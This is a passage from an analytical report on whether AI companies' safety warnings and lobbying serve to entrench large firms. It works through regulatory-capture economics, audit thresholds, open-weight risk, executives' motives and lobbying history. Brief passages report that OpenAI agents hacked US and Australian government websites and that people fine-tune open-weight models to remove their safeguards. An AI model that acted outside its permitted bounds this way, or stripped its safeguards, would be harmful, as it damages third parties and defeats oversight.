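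Stigler's best example for the AI dispute is the weight limits that American states set for trucks. By 1930 trucks were taking business from the railways. Weight limits protect roads, but Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of only 7,000 pounds on trucks that competed with the railways by serving two or more stations, and 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one. A given load does the same damage to the road either way, so the difference makes sense only as protection for the railways. But Stigler also found that states set looser limits for four-wheeled trucks where more of the highways had a good surface, so the public's interest in its roads probably shaped these laws too.

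Regulation doesn't always favour large firms, either. Stigler thought politics gives small firms more influence than they would have in an unregulated market. When the US government handed out quotas for imported oil in 1959, the smallest refineries got 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest got 3.8%. A safety law that exempts start-ups would fit this pattern. An essay in ProMarket, written fifty years after Stigler's article, argues that he "overclaims" when he says that industry acquires regulation "as a rule".

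Few companies admit that they want protection from competitors, and they don't need to if someone else makes a moral case for the rules that protect them. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, illustrated this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) with laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays in some American towns. Baptists campaigned for these laws because they disapproved of drink, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal alcohol without competition while the shops were shut. The two groups didn't have to meet or agree on anything.

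Yandle came to the idea while reviewing proposed regulations for a government body he joined in 1976. He expected companies to welcome help against expensive rules, but some feared he would get rid of the rules.

Yandle also described how costly rules can arise without any lobbying. Regulators prefer a single rule for everyone because it is easier to enforce, leaves them fewer decisions to get wrong and looks fair. For these reasons, a regulator might require the same audit of every AI developer and ruin small developers, even though no large one had asked for the audit.

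Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a firm gains from making its rivals' business more expensive. Raising rivals' costs is safer than the traditional method of cutting prices to drive them out, because a large firm that cuts prices loses money it may never win back. The rivals don't have to close for the strategy to work. Firms with higher costs tend to sell less, which lets the large firm raise its price or take more of the market straight away. Salop and Scheffman note that a compulsory product standard may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless" to the firm behind it.

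Their model has one large firm and many small competitors. The large firm profits from a rule if the rule raises the price it can charge, for the same quantity of sales, by more than it raises its own average cost. That price increase is:

price increase = c ÷ (1 + d ÷ ((1 − m) × s))

Here c is the increase in a small firm's cost of supplying one more unit, and m is the large firm's market share. The other two terms, d and s, are elasticities. When the price rises by 1%, customers buy d% less and small firms produce s% more.

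Suppose a rule adds $10 per customer to the small firms' costs, the large firm has half the market, d is 1 and s is 2. The price rises by $10 ÷ (1 + 1) = $5, so the large firm gains if compliance costs it less than $5 per customer. If customers are more willing to do without the product, so that d is 3, the price rises by only $2.50, and the large firm gains only if compliance costs it less than that.

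A firm can therefore gain from a rule that it must also follow. In the Pennington case, which Salop and Scheffman cite, a large coal producer allegedly encouraged a union to push up wages across the industry. The producer had to pay the higher wages too, but the increase hurt small mines more because they relied less on machinery.

### Who pays for an audit

The most common complaint about AI safety rules is that small developers can't afford the audits. An audit costs about the same however much the developer sells. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to pay for an audit that costs $2 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion a year, but 40% for a start-up that brings in $5 million, and it would probably put the start-up out of business.

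Now suppose the law applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million:

| Developer's yearly revenue | Cost of audit, no threshold | Cost of audit, $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.02% of revenue | 0.02% of revenue |
| $600 million | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| $5 million | 40% | Nothing |

With the threshold, the start-up has a small advantage over the large company instead of a crushing disadvantage.

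If the large company considers only its own profit, it should support the law when it gains more from weaker competition than it spends on complying. Suppose there is no threshold, the start-up closes, and half its customers move to the large company, which keeps 60 cents of every extra dollar as profit. The large company gains $1.5 million a year, which is less than the $2 million it pays for its own audit. If the law closes twenty such start-ups, the large company gains $30 million, far more than the audit costs. With the threshold, no start-up closes, so the large company spends $2 million on the audit and gains no customers.

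The large company also gains little if the start-ups pay for the audit and survive, even if the rule is hard on them. *Raising rivals fixed costs*, a later paper, points out that Salop and Scheffman were writing about variable costs. Their formula depends on what it costs a small firm to serve one more customer. A yearly fee doesn't change that cost, so a start-up that pays it and stays in business has no new reason to charge more. A fixed cost mainly helps the large firm by driving rivals out of business or discouraging new ones.

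Thresholds also create problems. A company approaching $500 million in revenue has a reason to stop growing, or to sell itself to a company that already pays for audits. If the threshold measures computing power instead of revenue, a non-profit group with almost no revenue could still exceed it. A start-up that builds on a free model from Meta could suffer if a law stopped Meta from releasing the model, even if the start-up itself were exempt.

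A rule that applies only to models above a certain size would normally leave start-ups alone, but critics sometimes overlook such thresholds or get them backwards. The commentator Erick Erickson, in a Townhall column that he says Anthropic's Claude wrote almost entirely, warns of a federal approval process based on model size in which "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not". Judging whether safety rules entrench large firms therefore requires looking at the thresholds in actual laws.

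### Why open weights are a special case

Developers can't monitor or recall model weights once they have released them, so a law that required either would force even Meta to keep its weights private. This is a much stronger form of exclusion than high compliance costs. A revenue threshold that exempts start-ups wouldn't prevent it, because large developers would still be covered.

An open developer can't rely on built-in safeguards, either. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. With enough data and effort this works on any model, so developers can only make it slow and expensive. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). If the developer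 publishes a fix, it protects only the people who install it.

Legal liability could also hurt open developers more than closed ones. For example, a closed developer might have a million customers who each pay $200 a year. If it had to pay for the harm its model causes, and this averaged $1 per user, it would owe $1 million, or 0.5% of its $200 million revenue. An open developer might have ten million copies of its model in use but earn money only from 100,000 customers who each pay $200 for support. At $1 per copy, it would owe $10 million, half of its $20 million revenue. The closed developer could cover the cost by charging each customer a dollar more, but the open developer has no way to charge the people who use the other 9.9 million copies.

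Some critics prefer liability to audits. Sacks objected to any approval process that "supersedes product liability", and Erickson's column argues that liability would cost Anthropic money because liability grows with what a product does. But it could cost open developers far more if courts held the original developer responsible for copies that other people run and modify. A law could avoid this by making whoever modified the model responsible, though the victim of a cyberattack may never find that person.

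### How much risk do open weights add?

If open weights are more dangerous than closed ones, a rule that is harder on open developers may be justified. Amodei made a version of this case in July 2026, in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, after people accused the company of wanting a ban on such models to protect its business. He denied that Anthropic had ever asked for one, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He worries about models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A capable enough model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years. Giving everyone the same model would then help attackers more than defenders. He wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and spoke favourably of proposals that would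 exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities.

Open weights can also make closed models less secure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to find weaknesses in closed models more easily by studying similar open models than by using the closed models alone.

Amodei was partly answering Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies had signed it by early August. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that more people can look for faults in an open model, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders never see. The July 2026 hack supports the last point, since the agents were running on an unreleased model inside OpenAI.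 The signatories want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms", not on an assumption that closed systems are safer.

Defenders of open models often argue that only the risk a model adds to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models should count. Suppose a terrorist group with no AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a weapon. Models that anyone can already download raise this to 3 in 1,000, and a new open-weight model would raise it to 3.1 in 1,000. Blocking the new model would prevent only the added 0.1, so it would be wrong to blame the model for the whole 3.1. Many frightening demonstrations show that a model will answer a dangerous question but leave out this comparison.

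This is a sensible way to judge one release, but it can mislead when applied to many. Once a model is released, its abilities count as part of what people can already do. Twenty releases that each added 0.1 in 1,000 would raise the chance from 3 to 5 in 1,000, and none of them would look dangerous alone. Waiting for demonstrated harm is also a bad plan if nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. Regulators would have to estimate the added risk before release, and for that, testers need to retrain the model to be harmful, as an attacker would. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes this point about worst-case assessments.

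By the Singapore document's estimate, the best open models are only several months behind the best closed ones. A rule that delayed one open release would therefore have a limited effect unless it also covered later models, including foreign ones. A delay of a few months could still be valuable if defenders used the time to repair vulnerable software.

Developers and governments also haven't agreed on how much added risk is too much. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found large differences in capability and risk even among the ten most downloaded open-weight models, so a single rule for all of them would make little sense. The danger also has to be weighed against what people lose when a developer keeps a model closed, which the Singapore document says could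 include open scientific research and a wider distribution of power.

### Why a supporter's profit does not show that a rule is bad

Companies in the United States have to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before they can sell it. The trials are expensive, and large companies can afford them far more easily than small ones. The economist Sam Peltzman uses this as an example of regulation that may do good on balance and still reduce competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug companies may well profit from the requirement, but that is no reason to let people sell untested drugs.

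Peltzman's other example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was meant to make banks safer and led many small banks to close. Andreessen cites the same law as proof that the bootleggers win, because the largest banks are now much larger than in 2008. To judge whether the law was worth having, we would also need to know how much it reduced the risk of another financial crisis.

Economic theory can't settle in advance whether a rule that raises rivals' costs does more harm than good. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, found that raising rivals' costs can leave the customers and firms in a market better or worse off overall. Prices sometimes fall, and production sometimes moves to a more efficient firm. Their general model puts the effects on everyone else into a separate term that it leaves undefined, and most of the benefit of preventing an engineered pandemic would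 belong there. The introduction to ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) warns against concluding from Stigler that regulation is always worse than the problem it is supposed to solve.

Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) pointed out that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. This reply from supporters of regulation is also weak, because an industry can thrive with only three companies in it, and the accusation was about which companies would survive.

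Stigler's discussion of oil import quotas suggests a better test, which is whether a rule enriches an industry more than its stated purpose requires. If it does, the stated purpose probably isn't the whole explanation. The usual defence of the quotas was that the country needed its own supply of oil in case of war. Stigler replied that a tariff would have served this purpose too, and the profits would have gone to the Treasury.

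A ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models would do badly on this test. Amodei himself says it would protect American AI companies from competition and do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Compulsory testing of the most capable models does better, provided the tests measure danger and an open model can pass them. Every open model, even a harmless one, would fail a test that required the developer to be able to switch it off remotely.

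### Four predictions

If safety talk protects large firms, closed developers should support safety rules and open developers should oppose them. This has partly happened. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported in July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But sincere belief would produce much the same pattern, because a company that thinks open release is dangerous will keep its own models closed and ask for rules. Companies that take a position against their commercial interest are more informative. Others are hard to classify, such as OpenAI, which had also signed the letter in defence of open weights less than two weeks after the Axios report.

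A large company's support for a rule that covers every developer proves little about its motives because, as the Pennington case shows, a firm may accept some cost to impose a larger one on its rivals. Its response to rules that are expensive for the largest developers and exempt everyone else is a better test. A large company that cares only about its market position can be expected to oppose such rules.

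If safety rules favour large firms, they should burden small and open developers most. This is the only one of the four predictions that matters if nobody is acting in bad faith, and testing it requires the text of the laws and figures for compliance costs. Small developers and open developers need to be assessed separately. If the laws burden neither group more than large closed developers, any lobbying intended to disadvantage them has so far failed.

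Finally, if companies use safety warnings to hold back rivals, they should warn more when competition gets tougher, such as when cheap open models start to take their customers. But AI has become more capable over the same period, which would lead sincere people to warn more too. Warnings that executives gave before they had a product or serious rivals would count against the claim, as would warnings that cost their companies sales.

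## Whether commercial interest explains the companies' warnings

If companies warn of catastrophe mainly to make money, the warnings should come from the executives who gain most from public fear, and to some extent they do. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and their companies' best models are all closed. Altman and Hassabis also backed Amodei's September 2026 essay on slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Hassabis said "points towards the right path forward", according to Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*.

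### Who warns and who doesn't

Other companies in much the same business have played the danger down. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI by June 2023, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Wired that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, declined in September 2026 to support an industry-wide slowdown, Financial Express reports. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. If talk of extinction reliably helped the sellers of closed models, these companies would have had a commercial reason to join in.

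People within the same company also disagree. Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the 2023 statement. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, but ten years later the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory signed a statement that society may need a way to buy time, according to the Greek business site Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*.

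The most direct denial came from Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI industry. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Huang said there was "a 0% chance" that the world would end in 2030, and that people who spread such fears "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". But Huang was talking only about 2030, and he called concerns about AI safety legitimate. A slowdown would probably cut Nvidia's sales, so his denial deserves as much suspicion as the warnings.

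| Company | What its leaders have said | How that could pay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the 2023 statement and backed a slower pace in 2026 | Expensive rules could hold back cheaper rivals |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed the statement and led the call for a slower pace | The same, and customers may see Anthropic as the careful choice |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis signed the statement and welcomed Amodei's essay | Rules could protect Google's closed models |
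| Microsoft | Nadella was unworried in 2023 | Customers who aren't afraid of AI buy more of it |
| Amazon | It sees no choice to make between progress and safety | It rents out the computers that AI runs on |
| Meta | Zuckerberg was dismissive in 2016; his AI chief gave a warning in 2026 | Denial could prevent rules against open models; a warning could reassure regulators |
| Nvidia | Huang saw no chance of doom by 2030 | Faster development sells more chips |

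Whatever a company's leaders say about AI safety, it's easy to find a way the company could profit from it. A possible profit is therefore weak evidence that anyone is lying.

The accusers also disagree about the motive. David Sacks thinks the companies want new rules that would hurt their competitors. Huang said they were "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have", which Financial Express took to mean protection from liability. Different companies could want different things, but greed doesn't predict much if it explains requests for stricter and looser law equally well.

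### Warnings from before the products

Older statements are more useful because the speakers had less to gain. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI "my number 1 risk for this century" in a 2011 interview, when the company was a year old and had nothing to sell. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic, though the paper is mostly about accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase.

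So these founders didn't invent the danger to sell chatbots, though they may still have found warning about it useful. OpenAI began as a non-profit that promised to develop AI safely, and fear of what others might build gave donors and researchers a reason to support it. Altman joked in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

Altman's emphasis has also shifted since then. In November 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and his essay *The Intelligence Age*, published in September 2024, didn't mention extinction. In September 2026 he called for a slower pace. He may have changed his mind as the technology changed, but the pattern also fits someone who has a real worry and mentions it when it is convenient.

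In an interview for Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), Amodei said he wanted to say these things "more forcefully, more publicly" as powerful systems came closer. That is a sensible reason to speak up, but commercial interest would also explain the timing, since Anthropic's annualised revenue tripled between March and July 2025.

### The Google memo of 2023

The best-known suspicious coincidence dates from May 2023. On 4 May the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer, *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*. (A moat is a lasting advantage over competitors.) The weights of Meta's first Llama model had leaked in March, and within weeks outsiders were improving it at very little cost. The engineer concluded that neither Google nor OpenAI could expect to stay far ahead of free models. Less than four weeks after the memo was published, Altman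 and Hassabis signed the statement on extinction.

The memo shows that someone inside a large AI company saw open models as a serious commercial threat, so there was a motive for shutting them out. But the engineer was giving a personal opinion, and he recommended that Google publish more of its own work and try to lead the open-source community, not that it frighten governments. Google later released Gemma, a family of open-weight models, which is closer to the memo's advice than to the plan to shut out open models that some people read into it.

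The alarm had also started before the leak. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. ChatGPT had appeared four months earlier and GPT-4 that same month, and their success is enough to explain both the rush to build open models and the many warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly argues that ChatGPT attracted money to AI, and that faster development then made people more worried.

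### The share listings of 2026

Amodei's September essay came ten weeks before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, and the stakes of Amodei and six co-founders were worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the leading companies were building "a wall or a moat" and "using the safety as the reason". His version of the entrenchment claim doesn't depend on a law. The Los Angeles Times reported that smaller competitors will struggle to get money and computing power if investors and chip suppliers regard Anthropic and OpenAI as the safest bets.

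Investors had a simpler reason to want Anthropic's shares, which was its revenue growth. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about thirteen times as much as a year earlier. A call to slow down also may not make a growing company look more valuable. Anthropic planned to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post. But companies list every serious risk in a prospectus, partly because investors may sue over one that they leave out, so the passage is poor evidence that the warning was either sincere or marketing.

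### Jacob Coxon and other insiders

Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning after four months, because employees must stay for six before they own any, he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. In his resignation post, which had more than 115 million views within a day or so, he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives".

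According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers phrase their fears carefully in the press "to sound sensible" and express them more openly in private. A company that used fear to sell its products would voice more fear in public than in private. But this is one person's account of private conversations, and outsiders can't check it.

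Coxon still owns OpenAI shares, so he has some financial interest. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that when a Stanford professor asked him in November why he didn't give them up, he answered, "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money." It is unclear which way the shares would bias him. They would probably lose value if governments took his advice and stopped the race, but they would gain value if fear really works as advertising. Anyone who uses the shares to discredit him has to assume that fear works as advertising, which is part of what the critics are trying to prove.

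*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed Coxon's warning. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that they were not clearly on track to have one. His reply would be strange marketing, since he was telling customers and regulators that the company isn't ready for what it is building, though some people took it that way.

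Later that month Palisade Research, a safety non-profit, released video testimonials from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The staff said their fears were sincere, and that their employers celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Palisade campaigns on this subject and collected the videos itself, so they don't show how common such views are. The Jerusalem Post's account suggests that some employees hold these views even though they go against their career interests.

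Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, reached a similar view of the companies' leaders. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), he drew on years of judging corporate spin to conclude that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". This is only a journalist's impression, but Albergotti has met them, and most of their accusers are guessing at their motives.

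Coxon himself distrusts the companies. In November he said they "only give lip service to slowing down" so that their employees don't leave in large numbers. Keeping staff is also a commercial motive, and a plausible one, but lip service would help keep them only if many were truly afraid.

Academics have less at stake than any of these people. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Yoshua Bengio spent his career at a university. He now runs a non-profit that raises money for safer AI, but both he and Hinton were famous before they warned about extinction. Anyone who attributes their warnings to company profits would have to show that the companies influenced them.

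### Donors, evaluators and companies

Critics answer that supposedly independent experts often depend on money connected to the companies. Amodei wants to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. The conservative site Hot Air claims that these evaluators belong to a movement his friends and investors built, so his plan would have Anthropic's associates audit its competitors.

Some of the ties are real. Two investors in Anthropic helped pay for the AI Impacts surveys, the best-known evidence that AI researchers are worried about extinction. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Moskovitz's fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Both organisations funded the surveys.

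Tallinn's funding of both the researchers and Anthropic is a fair reason to look closely at the surveys' methods, but it doesn't show that the concern began as a way to protect an investment. He co-founded a Cambridge research centre on existential risk in 2012, nine years before he could invest in Anthropic. He probably funded both because he was already worried.

Evaluators' independence today is a more practical problem. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's AI testing centre, told the Associated Press that the companies were planning to set their own auditing terms and choose their evaluators. A company could then avoid any evaluator likely to embarrass it. Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluator that has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Transluce nevertheless revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had hacked US and Australian government websites, the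 Los Angeles Times reported. So working with a company doesn't always keep an evaluator quiet, though we can't tell from one case how often it does.

Hot Air exaggerates when it says the plan would "necessarily" depend on Anthropic's circle. By the site's own summary, Amodei would also accept evaluators who came directly from the government.

### What the six-week delay cost

Companies give up almost nothing by issuing warnings, so actions that require a sacrifice are more informative. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Dozens of engineers had already moved from making models more capable to work such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following,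 according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so the delay is hard to verify. Hot Air quotes a social media post that accuses the company of missing a deadline and then rebranding the delay as "heroic moral restraint". The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* is just as sarcastic about the announcement, but points to evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. That earlier disclosure also makes the announcement less impressive, because Anthropic was presenting old news as a new act of leadership.

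The delay will probably do little for safety. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and work at other companies continue in the meantime. Amodei wrote in September that an extra "year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but gaining even one year would take more than 120 delays of three days each.

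This estimate covers only the benefit to the world. To judge Anthropic's motive, we need to know what the delay cost the company, which could be a lot even if the benefit was small. Suppose the next model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%. The company took in about $850 million a week in the first nine months of 2026, so launching the model six weeks late would cost it roughly $500 million in sales. The offering price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, so the lost sales would equal about 0.03% of the company's value. If the announcement made investors even slightly more confident, shareholders gained more than they lost.

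Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, and the essay may have contributed. However, an index company was adding Anthropic to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares, so Tech Trenches declines to say how much of the rise was due to the essay.

An earlier decision is better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Losing such a lead hurts a company more than starting a training run late. But Anthropic may also have feared lawsuits or political trouble if it released the model too early. Zvi Mowshowitz seems about right in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes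 had less choice than it seemed.

OpenAI has also made sacrifices. It paused the training of its most advanced models and held back a powerful one, though both companies launched other new models in the same month. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much they need everyone to act together, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". An executive who truly fears extinction might still refuse to slow down, reasoning that a less careful rival would take the lead. That reasoning suits the executive, but it could still be correct.

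### Whether fear works as advertising

When a company warns that its product might overpower humanity, it implies that the product is very impressive. Quartz described Amodei's January 2026 essay as, among other things, "a positioning statement".

This is a weak explanation of how Anthropic gets its customers. Amodei said in 2025 that most of the company's revenue came from other businesses that build its models into their own products. These businesses can spend an afternoon trying a model on their own work and comparing it with a rival's. They can't learn from a prediction about extinction whether the model can fix their software.

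Investors are different because they pay for profits that may be decades away. Someone who believes AI will soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity may well conclude that its owners will be rich if humanity survives. Researchers could test this by showing investors the same company accounts with and without a warning of catastrophe, then asking what they would pay for the shares. Without such evidence, the advertising theory remains a reasonable guess about investors.

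### Whether fear of extinction distracts people

Others besides Emily Bender argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* criticises the editorial in a discussion of how the public debate handles risk.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of existential risk distract ordinary readers from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with a total of 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control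 group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the quality of the writing would not vary with the topic.

Afterwards, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how serious they would be. The extinction headlines slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction theory is right, ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time.

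| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Clear of chance after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| | Third | +0.11 | No |

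The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5% standard, three or four would pass by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which just missed the standard after correction and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. "No consistent evidence of distraction" is therefore a fair summary, and the paper's title slightly overstates the result. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

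A participant can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee has limited time and a foundation has limited money. The ratings therefore don't show whether attention to one risk takes time or money away from the other. The experiments also measured the effect of only a few headlines on one occasion, and years of front-page stories might have a larger effect.

Hoes and Gilardi studied members of the public, so their results can't show whether warnings of extinction change what lawmakers work on or what investors believe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise says that the experiments count against a simple theory about individual readers but don't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Kayser-Bril's account of the EU negotiations is about this kind of institutional distraction, so a survey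 of newspaper readers could not refute it.

### What evidence of motive can settle

Evidence about executives' motives can refute the harshest version of the entrenchment claim, that they made the danger up. Several of them described the danger before they had products, and many of their employees evidently believe in it. The milder version, that sincere people also use the danger to their advantage, is much harder to refute because sincere people and opportunists would often act the same way. How large the danger is and what effects a law would have are separate questions from motive.

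Commercial interest may also distort a sincere person's beliefs. It could lead executives to understate the danger just as easily as to exaggerate it, though critics usually assume they exaggerate. A company that builds AI needs its staff, customers and investors to think the danger is manageable and the company is the right one to manage it. The commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti cites, accuses Anthropic of this and says its decision to keep building AI makes it seem acceptable for anybody to do so. Zvi similarly argues that Amodei has to believe good management can make the risk very small, since otherwise Anthropic's strategy would make no sense.

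If they are right, Amodei's reassuring claim that the world will be safer if Anthropic stays at the frontier deserves more suspicion than the rest of his message. That belief is worth a great deal of money to Anthropic's shareholders, while the belief that AI could kill everyone is awkward for someone who sells AI.

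## What AI companies have lobbied for

Companies' requests to governments are easier to find out than their executives' beliefs. Until 2026 most large closed developers asked for lighter rules. If they were using talk of danger to hold back rivals, they would instead ask for the rules that hurt those rivals most. Anthropic was the main exception to the push for lighter rules, and OpenAI moved towards Anthropic's position during the summer of 2026.

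### A licence in Washington, lighter rules in Brussels

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability, with the power to take licences away from developers that broke its safety standards. Gary Marcus, a scientist who often criticises the industry, also wanted an agency. IBM's witness preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

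People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture often cite this hearing. It fits the theory well because a licence lets the state control who may enter a market, one of the four things George Stigler thought an industry might want. But Altman also said that the rules should not slow down small start-ups and open-source projects, and that he had in mind models more capable than those then on sale. In May 2025 he told another Senate hearing that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

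In Europe, by contrast, OpenAI sent officials a paper in September 2022 arguing that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself "high-risk", a category that carries strict duties under the EU's AI Act. Time magazine revealed the paper in June 2023, five weeks after Altman's testimony. Between the testimony and Time's report, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the act, then withdrew the threat within days.

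A company that wanted expensive rules to burden its rivals should have welcomed the European act, because smaller European developers would have had to obey it too. The two positions make more sense if OpenAI wanted to look responsible without taking on many new obligations. The proposed American licence was vague, and Congress was unlikely to adopt it soon, while the European law was nearly finished.

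Small developers can be good at lobbying too. Mistral, a French start-up that releases open-weight models, lobbied in Brussels, where its co-founder Cédric O, a former high-level French official, pushed for a provision that would exempt the company.

### What policy experts feared in early 2024

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), asked people who work on AI policy how companies influence it in the United States. They held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and a foundation. Four interviews were with Europeans. The team did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

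Interviewees most often named agenda-setting (15 of 17 interviews), in which companies influence which problems and solutions politicians discuss. For example, companies told politicians that regulation would make America lose an "AI arms race" with China. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and companies' control of the information that reaches policymakers in 9. Influence over the media and the deference companies receive because of their status each came up in 7.

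Most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and two doubted this was happening. One said that developers weren't yet seeking protection because they hadn't made their products profitable. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars, presumably because so few firms could enter the market anyway.

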